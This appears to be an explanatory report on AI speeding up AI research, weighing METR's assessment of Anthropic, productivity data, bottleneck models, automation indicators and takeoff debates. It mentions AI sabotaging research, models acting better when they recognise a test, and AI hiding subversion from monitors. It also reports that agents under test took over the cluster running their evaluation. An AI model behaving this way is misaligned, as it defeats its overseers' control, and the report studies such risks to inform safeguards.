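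Logarithmic returns to team size would greatly change the growth equation. Suppose a team's output starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the team doubles. Suppose also that each doubling of software doubles the team but takes 26% more research than the last (a β of one third). The fourth software doubling then takes half as long as the first. Later doublings take progressively longer, and the twelfth takes longer than the first, so progress speeds up for a while but never explodes.

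However, much of the effect that Davidson and Houlden predict does not depend on large teams. In their formula, faster thinking alone would make progress more than five times as fast, even if the extra copies added nothing. Patel makes a similar point about today's systems, which he says already work at about ten times human speed and need no nights or weekends off. He therefore expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human. This answers the argument about teams well, but it does not solve the shortage of compute for experiments, because researchers who think faster also run out of results to analyse sooner.

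The experiments Naam cites also measure something narrower than AI research. He accepts that more agents can solve many separate problems faster, and much software progress may consist of separate, modest improvements. His doubt is about conceptual breakthroughs. OpenAI's mathematical result, which came from around 10,000 agents working at the same time, does not resolve that doubt because, as Naam points out, the size of the team doesn't show what each additional agent contributed. A run with 100 agents on the same problem would show more.

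Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that large teams of agents might disappoint in practice because loss and repetition increase as a developer applies more agents and compute to a problem. Friction at each step reduces the gains, even while models keep getting better at every narrow task. The article draws on the "complexity brake," an older idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

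The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. According to Smith, they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also fit an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The growth equation already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so rising costs alone do not settle the question. Past spending also paid for ever larger training runs, which a software-driven explosion would by definition have to do without.

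In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of software progress that a single measure would combine. More capable models can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient models do more research per chip on the tasks they can already do. In his model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. Using recent data, he estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough but that efficiency is close to the threshold and could fall on either side. An explosion happens in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and for training, so 49% is the chance of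 an explosion if neither shortage prevents one.

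## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Whether an intelligence explosion is close depends partly on how much AI contributes to research today. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build AI. The main exception is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to a summary that Mowshowitz reproduces, the information they received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute Anthropic used for training, its past gains in algorithmic efficiency, its headcount, its spending on AI agents and the amount of code its teams wrote. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed topics that left out the most sensitive matters. In a few cases Anthropic withheld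 information altogether.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. Their help made the data easier to interpret, but it also means that the company under review did part of the analysis. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, though, so it was not trying to confirm its own view.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this judgement on everything its team saw and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. An estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, covers only AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

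METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its 80% figure for AI's share applies to October 2026, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can roughly check the 1.9 figure against METR's published chart of the index scores, but they can't check the 80% because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

Together, the two numbers imply that AI less than doubles Anthropic's pace of progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, and AI multiplies this by about 1.6.

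Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this view than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further gains. METR nonetheless concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

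Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

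METR also looked for shortages that could slow the feedback loop, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

If the finding is right, it counts against Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of the elasticity of substitution. At that value, AI could have sped up Anthropic's research only if the company's compute for experiments had also started to grow faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different input. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports Garicano and Imas's finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.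 Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

### Where the 1.9 comes from

METR estimates the speed-up by fitting one line to the AECI scores of Anthropic's models up to October 2025 and another to the scores of later models, then dividing the second slope by the first. The recent line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one rose by about 15.

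The answer depends on which models go into each line and what shape the lines take. Several alternatives come from METR, Anthropic's own documents and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a reader redrew METR's chart.

| Choice | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| The same index with newer, unreleased models added (METR's main estimate) | 1.9 |
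| A one-off jump at Claude Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 after the jump |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| Lowest and highest results from different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 and 2.9 |

Part of the jump at Mythos may be a one-time gain from size, because Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, Anthropic's earlier flagship. A single straight line drawn through such a gain looks steeper than the underlying trend. METR's assessment argues against a jump as the whole explanation. But dprkay, who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several ways, finds that a jump followed by a moderate acceleration also fits the data well.

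Two of the unreleased models on the chart also have the same dates as public models and score within 1.6 to 1.7 points of them, a gap of about three weeks of progress at the new pace. Dprkay thinks each unreleased model and its public counterpart are versions of the same model. If so, the two add less independent evidence for the new trend than two separate models would.

The choice of baseline may matter even more. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI on Epoch's public index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's pace did not speed up like this then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup could not be the same gain from reasoning models, a year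 later.

This would explain why the speed-up falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. It also fits METR's concessions that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025 and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam likewise thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier.

It is harder to explain why the pace has stayed high. Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so a company needs its research labour to grow faster just to hold the new pace. Anthropic could not hire people quickly enough to provide that labour. But OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, even though its AI agents were at first too weak to supply much labour. A lasting acceleration therefore does not prove that AI is doing the extra work. The OpenAI comparison is less useful for 2026, when its researchers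 had capable agents too. METR's redacted evidence presumably bears on this point.

Benchmarks could also exaggerate the gain. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or language model can grade. Developers train their models heavily on such tasks, and a company that tuned its models to the benchmarks in its own index would inflate the scores further.

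The estimate could also be too low. METR lists signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and cases in which AECI grew more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How productive the researchers would have to be

If AI alone had doubled the overall pace of progress, it would have had to make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works out how much more in three steps.

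First, AI progress comes from more training compute as well as better software. If the two used to contribute equally and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for different assumptions and for the possibility that some of the acceleration has other causes.

Second, if labour and compute for experiments have equal weight, as in Davidson and Houlden's formula, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

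Third, the easier ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the necessary gain would be around tenfold, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less. A tenfold gain here means that a researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is more than ten assistants working in parallel would achieve.

Anthropic's employees have reported gains of about this size. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

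Cotra finds the match with her own estimate surprisingly close. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering them and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. Since the tenfold figure is also very uncertain, the agreement may be a coincidence.

There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a wider survey by METR (2026), also from May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

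Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as having technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely.

Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In a METR trial using data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. METR started a larger trial that August, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its results. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work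 without AI, so the people who gained most were probably missing from the data. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The early result is therefore out of date, and no comparable figure has replaced it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the measure counts the quantity of code, not its quality.

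Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold figure still implies a large gain. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each line of code still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would then fill all their time. The eightfold rise means that other work did not limit researchers in this way. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output.

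Kwa's calculation assumes that the new code is as useful and as concise as the old. A commenter on his post describes how the new code could be less useful. If coding takes little time, a team can test many more ideas but may find good ones only about as often as before. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### Measures of automation

Another measure is how much of the research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they are not independent.

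Even if the ratings are right, this share cannot account for the whole acceleration. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any further speed-up would have to come from the work that people still lead, which fits METR's finding that AI mostly acts as an assistant.

Based on its own measurements of the length and difficulty of tasks its models can do, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four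 to eight hours.

Naam found the same release much less impressive, reading the monthly data from January to July as flat. In November, OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method. In his newer article, Naam finds that performance improved between June and October, but far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. He calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes, and that Google's do so on tasks that take about nine minutes. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI used.

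Forecasts based on benchmarks give much longer task lengths. Among the models METR had tested, every five points on Epoch's index corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time. Naam finds that this rule gives task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's data show and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's times are those of a skilled programmer, and a specialist may finish up to ten times sooner, but that explains only part of the gap.

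Naam's 16-minute figure contradicts OpenAI's research intern less than it seems to, because the figure describes what a model can do reliably by itself. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows human direction, and the successful long tasks include those in which a person stepped in. Naam's data also do not refute METR's estimate, since a model that is reliable for only 16 minutes can still speed up a researcher who gives it dozens of short jobs a day. The data do suggest that replacing researchers is much further off than benchmark scores imply. Anthropic has not published comparable data, as Naam complains, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its models do better on real work.

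Epoch's public index has also stayed close to its recent trend. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 a year Epoch gives for the period since September 2024.

This trend already includes an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted unseen data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, driven by reasoning models. The frontier's steady pace after its 2024 speedup is compatible with Anthropic speeding up a year later, because a company that is catching up does not move the frontier until it takes the lead. Epoch's index also leaves out models that exist only inside companies, so it could miss a very recent acceleration.

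Better tests of public models would help, but they are becoming harder to build. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

A company can double its rate of progress and still be far from an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues conclude in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback loop in AI research does not yet sustain itself.

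The feedback loop from AI progress to faster AI research sustains itself only if its strength, f, reaches 1. Below that, progress is 1/(1 − f) times as fast as growing supplies of chips and staff would make it without AI. At f = 0.5, progress is twice as fast, but it would fade if the supplies of chips and staff stopped growing.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of f. If AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, f is about 0.4. At the ends of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3 gives an f of about 0.2 and a speed-up of 3 gives about 0.5, if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in each case. Naam claims that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to an f of 0.1 to 0.2. The two estimates differ, but neither is near 1, which agrees with Cunningham and colleagues.

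The estimate assumes that each gain feeds into the next quickly. If a better model takes months to change how researchers work, some of its effect does not yet show up in the pace of progress, and f is higher than 0.4. It will also rise if AI takes over more of the research. Doubling the strength of the loop, from 0.4 to 0.8, would triple the pace, from about 1.7 times what chips and staff alone would achieve to 5 times, though the loop still could not sustain itself.

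## Whether partial automation gives warning

If AI takes over research piece by piece, each task it automates should speed up research a little, gradually strengthening the feedback loop. The hopeful argument is that progress will then accelerate visibly while people still do part of the work, so companies and governments will see an intelligence explosion coming and can prepare before humans are out of the loop.

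Partial automation gives useful warning only if automation is gradual and its early stages speed up progress enough for someone to measure. The people who could respond then have to notice the acceleration, believe that AI is causing it and act before AI takes over the remaining tasks.

### Tasks that resist automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation has gone furthest in the coding that the middle stages require. In April 2026, Anthropic described its own acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". So automation has been gradual so far.

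It is less clear which tasks will be automated last. The usual candidate is research judgement, such as deciding which direction deserves a year's work, but Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. They also describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Meanwhile, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. The tasks that seem hardest to people may not be the last that AI learns, and Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

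### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI does a share f of the research k times as fast as people used to, and people do the rest at their old speed. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the fraction of researchers' time that the automated work used to take, not the earlier f that measured the strength of the feedback loop. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law.

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI works 50 times as fast as people. If AI does half the project, its half takes one day, but people still need 50 days for theirs. The project takes 51 days, so research is about twice as fast. If AI does 95%, people need five days and AI needs 1.9, so research is about 14.5 times as fast. If AI does everything, the project takes two days, so research is 50 times as fast.

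In principle, the early stages are therefore easy to notice. Anyone with good data should see research speed double, and by 95% automation the acceleration would be obvious. But the speed-up goes from 1 to 14.5 as the first 95% of the work is automated and from 14.5 to 50 as the last 5% is, so the last 5% produces more than 70% of the total gain. At full automation, a safeguard already adapted to the 95% stage would face about three and a half times as much research in each month of delay as it did at that stage.

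How sudden this feels depends on how fast the human share shrinks. If AI starts with 50% of the work and takes over another ten percentage points every quarter, the speed-up goes from 2 to 2.4, 3.2, 4.6 and 8.5, and then jumps to 50 in the fifth quarter. If the human share instead halves every quarter, the speed-up goes from 2 to 3.8, 7, 12, 20 and 28. It never more than doubles in a quarter, but it passes 10 in the third quarter instead of the fifth.

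By Anthropic's figures, the share of its research that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in half a year. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by the end of that year. On that path, the steepest part of the curve would last about six months. The extrapolation is a rough guide at best, because the share of work that Claude leads under human supervision is not the same as the share that is fully automated.

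The size of the final leap also depends on k. In one experiment, METR used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions, recorded by seven of its staff in January 2026, would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. At k = 13, research is about 8 times as fast when AI does 95% of the work and 13 times as fast when it does everything, so automating the last 5% speeds up research by a factor of only 1.6. But better models would raise k and make the final leap larger.

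Some of the last human tasks may also disappear without any new AI ability. As AI does more of the research, people spend more of their time checking it. In the 95% example, suppose people spend four of the five human days reviewing the AI's work. A company in a hurry could skip the review and cut the project from 6.9 days to 2.9, almost exactly the gain from automating those four days. No test of the model would predict this jump, because the model would not have changed.

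### When researchers shift to other tasks

The bottleneck formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. In practice, when code becomes quick to produce, researchers choose projects that need more code and less of the work that is still slow. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can measure how easily one kind of research task replaces another, just as it does for labour and compute. The bottleneck formula is the case where σ is zero. The table shows how the speed-up changes when σ is above zero, with k still at 50.

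| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Fixed mix (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 1) | Close substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 25.5 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 23 | 40 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 41 | 48 |
| 99% | 34 | 48 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When substitution is easier, research speeds up earlier. With close substitutes, there is hardly any jump at the end, but research would already be 25 times as fast when AI did half of it, so any warning useful for safeguards would have to come before AI had taken over much of the work. The argument that partial automation gives warning is strongest when substitution is neither very easy nor very hard, because early automation then produces a clear but moderate acceleration.

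Kwa used the same kind of model to estimate researchers' productivity from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's engineers merge. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and σ is 1, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. With a fixed mix of tasks, coding eight times as fast would make a researcher only 1.8 times as productive, and researchers could not have produced eight times as much code however fast they coded.

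The choice of σ makes little difference to Kwa's answer. If σ is 0.5, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for engineers to produce eight times as much code, and the overall gain is about 2.7. If σ is 2, coding needs to be only 4.8 times as fast, and the gain is about 2.9. The gains are similar because engineers would have written far more than eight times as much code if coding had become extremely fast and extra code were also very valuable. Kwa thinks σ is probably above 0.5, since a lower value would mean that Anthropic's staff now spend less than about 17% of their time coding.

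Kwa's estimate is weakest in its reliance on the amount of code, because AI may write more lines for the same task. In METR's early trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task, a figure Kwa considers shaky. Correcting for it lowers his estimate to about 2.1. His METR colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it may have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and a gain of 1.6. Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8. AI already wrote most of the code when this rise began, so longer code can explain only a small part of it. His central guess is about 2.5.

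Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, even researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make research only about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

Researchers' productivity rises before the pace of progress does, so a company that measured productivity well would get an earlier warning than any benchmark gives. But outsiders can't see it, and a company that measured it badly, for instance by counting lines of code, could get a false alarm or false reassurance.

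### When automation reaches the hard tasks quickly

In the fixed-mix formula, the tasks that people still do limit the speed-up. If AI did its share of the work, f, instantly, research would be 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so it could be at most 20 times as fast while people did 5% of it. But the limit rises whenever AI takes over another task. If the human share halved every year, the limit would double every year, and research could keep accelerating while people still did part of it.

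In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion with a fuller economic model. It links several sectors whose discoveries help each other. For example, better software improves chip design, and better chips speed up software research. It also includes a financial feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation moves through the remaining tasks fast enough.

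In one simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, software research is fully automated and AI does 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. Six years would be plenty of time for a company to respond and possibly enough for a legislature, but most of the growth in such a curve comes near the end.

The result does not show how likely this is, because that depends on how quickly AI masters the hard tasks, and Chan and colleagues found no data on this. Davidson and Houlden, two of the four authors, also wrote the simulation of a software intelligence explosion, so the two models are not independent. Still, the model weakens the common reassurance that people's involvement in research shows, by itself, that an explosion is far away. AI may be about to take over the remaining tasks, or may already be taking them over fast enough to cause an explosion.

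### Whether anyone notices: the test of 2026

A speed-up can go unseen outside the company for months, and people who do see it may not believe it. The events of 2026 were a fair test of this. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled while AI was still mostly assisting people, so acceleration did come before full automation, which is consistent with the hopeful argument.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company's safety case overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also urged Anthropic to report other evidence that would change earlier than staff survey results.

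Outsiders looking for faster capability gains had trouble seeing them because they showed mainly in unreleased models. On Anthropic's capability index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above it, so Mythos looked like an exception.

Several specialists were surprised, including METR's own team. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz found their surprise strange, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

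The doubters had good reasons, though. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had slowed them down. When METR surveyed technical workers in 2026, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, probably because they remembered that result. Epoch AI had also traced an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, so faster progress alone didn't show that AI was doing the research. If METR is right about Anthropic, this caution was reasonable given the evidence in 2025 but out of date a year later.

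The gain from automation also becomes harder to measure as it grows. In METR's later trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so a trial can miss a growing part of the gain.

METR measures the acceleration from October 2025, and its conclusions describe Anthropic as of October 2026. In that year, the company made about as much progress as it would have in two years at the old pace. Outsiders received a warning, but much of the acceleration had already happened by the time the best evidence arrived.

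### Indicators of automation

Better measurements could shorten that delay. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14, some tracking automation directly and others tracking how well people can still oversee it. They discuss the weaknesses of each, and the table lists the main ones.

| Indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Tests leave out long, vague projects, and models may have seen the answers in training |
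| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Results change with the skill of the people and the choice of tasks |
| Tests of whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | A good catch rate does not show whether AI would try sabotage unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Models may recognise a test and behave better than usual |
| Falling compute needed for a given ability | The cause may be better data or larger training runs rather than AI labour |
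| Staff surveys on productivity | People misjudge their gains, and stop counting tasks they no longer do |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
| How researchers spend their time | Time can shift because the company's priorities change |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Reviewers may miss the kinds of error that AI makes |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | An AI that hides its attempts well lowers the count |
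| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Companies may keep hiring until AI can do the last human tasks |
| How the company divides its compute | Customer demand can change the division |
| Compute's share of research spending | Bigger training runs or dearer chips also raise it |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without looking |

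Some of these weaknesses shrink when a company combines indicators. Growing use of AI agents inside a company could mean that the whole company is growing, but automation is a better explanation if internal use grows much faster than customers' use. Similarly, growing AI involvement in important decisions is more worrying when defects in AI-produced work are also rising.

Companies would collect most of the data on automation themselves and might understate it if they feared government intervention, so outside auditors would need to check the figures. Most of the indicators also lag, because they record automation that has already happened. AI systems' scores on research tasks can change earlier, but nobody knows how to reliably convert them into a forecast of when automation will arrive or how much it will speed up research.

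The most serious difficulty for safeguards follows from the bottleneck formula. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the indicators. With a fixed mix of tasks and k at 50, raising automation from 95% to 99% more than doubles the speed of research, but a change of four percentage points in a staff survey could easily be noise. Companies could make the change easier to spot by reporting the share of work that people still do, which falls by four fifths, from 5% to 1%, though they would still need to measure a very small share accurately.

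People also have to decide how to interpret the indicators. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan, Padarath and colleagues do not clearly specify when automation becomes excessive. Anthropic reports its contributors' productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to oversee AI agents, but has not said what levels would make it limit its use of the agents. Unless companies or regulators set such levels beforehand, they will begin to argue about them only after the indicators have moved, when faster research has already made delay more harmful.

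## How likely a jump is compared with continuous progress

Indicators of automation are most useful if AI abilities rise in small steps, because people then get several readings before the critical one. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether progress will be that gradual.

### The case for continuity

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave the best-known argument for gradual progress in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the world, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. That system would already be very valuable, so companies would pay to build and use it. By the time the better system arrived, the world would have adjusted to its predecessor, and the last step would add little. Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving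 AI will come before AI that is excellent at it.

He also proposed an economic test. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double, while doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be unprecedented. It counts as slow because governments would experience four years of this faster growth before the economy doubled in one.

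The argument gives the order of events but not the time between them. It also assumes that companies use the weaker system where others can see it. If a company keeps its best models for its own research, the weaker system has no visible effect on the economy, and the stronger one may follow within months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adoption by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because fields such as medicine demand evidence of safety first. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects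 to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

This is a good reason to expect time for labour law or education policy to adapt. It is less reassuring when a system can do harm before anyone adopts it. For example, Christiano (2026) recounts in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation.

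History gives some idea of how often technologies jump. AI Impacts, a research group, examined 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It measured each sudden advance by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain. It found ten advances that clearly equaled more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

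The first nuclear weapons were the largest of these jumps. They released so much more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives that the old trend would have taken about 7,000 years to match them. However, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. Whether a technology jumped can therefore depend on the measure used.

Large jumps do happen, then, but they are uncommon, and the study probably overstates how common they are because its researchers chose some trends on suspicion of a jump. The record is also a poor guide to automated AI research because AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years' progress. Davidson and Houlden's central forecast, three years of AI progress in less than one, would fall well short of that. The study could therefore have left out many accelerations of the size they forecast, even though each could easily happen too fast for a legislature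 to respond.

### The case for abruptness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for the opposing view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar design, yet humans built cities and spacecraft. He infers that modest improvements in general intelligence can lead to enormous differences in achievement.

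Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. Once technology began to help human ancestors survive, natural selection favoured that skill and it improved quickly. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, so they should miss fewer easy improvements. This reply is persuasive for abilities that companies have pursued for years, but less so for a new kind of training that nobody has yet tried at scale.

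Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, started by Enrico Fermi's team in 1942. Neutrons released more neutrons, and the reaction died away as long as each produced fewer than one on average. The team slowly withdrew a control rod, and at an average of about 1.0006 the reaction began to sustain itself. A tiny, smooth change in the input had completely changed the reactor's behaviour. But just above the threshold the reaction took about two minutes to double, and the team could stop it at will. The danger of a threshold depends on how far past it the system goes before anyone reacts. The rough estimate of 0.4 for Anthropic's feedback loop is still some way below the corresponding threshold.

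AI agents may become useful for research only above some threshold of reliability. For example, an agent may have to complete 100 steps in a row, where one mistake ruins the result.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A small rise in an agent's success rate at each step can make it dependable on long tasks that it used to fail almost every time. Learning to check its own work could produce much of that rise at once. If an agent with a 95% success rate at each step caught nine in ten of its mistakes and redid those steps once, its chance of completing a 100-step task would rise from 0.6% to about 48%.

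Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, quotes one researcher who calls such a threshold a "bootstrapping level." His simple example is "Can the model evaluate its own answers?" He expects human time to stop limiting progress once models can do this. Other participants thought judging ideas would be much harder than evaluating answers, because even experts with decades of experience are bad at predicting which ideas will matter.

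### Emergent abilities

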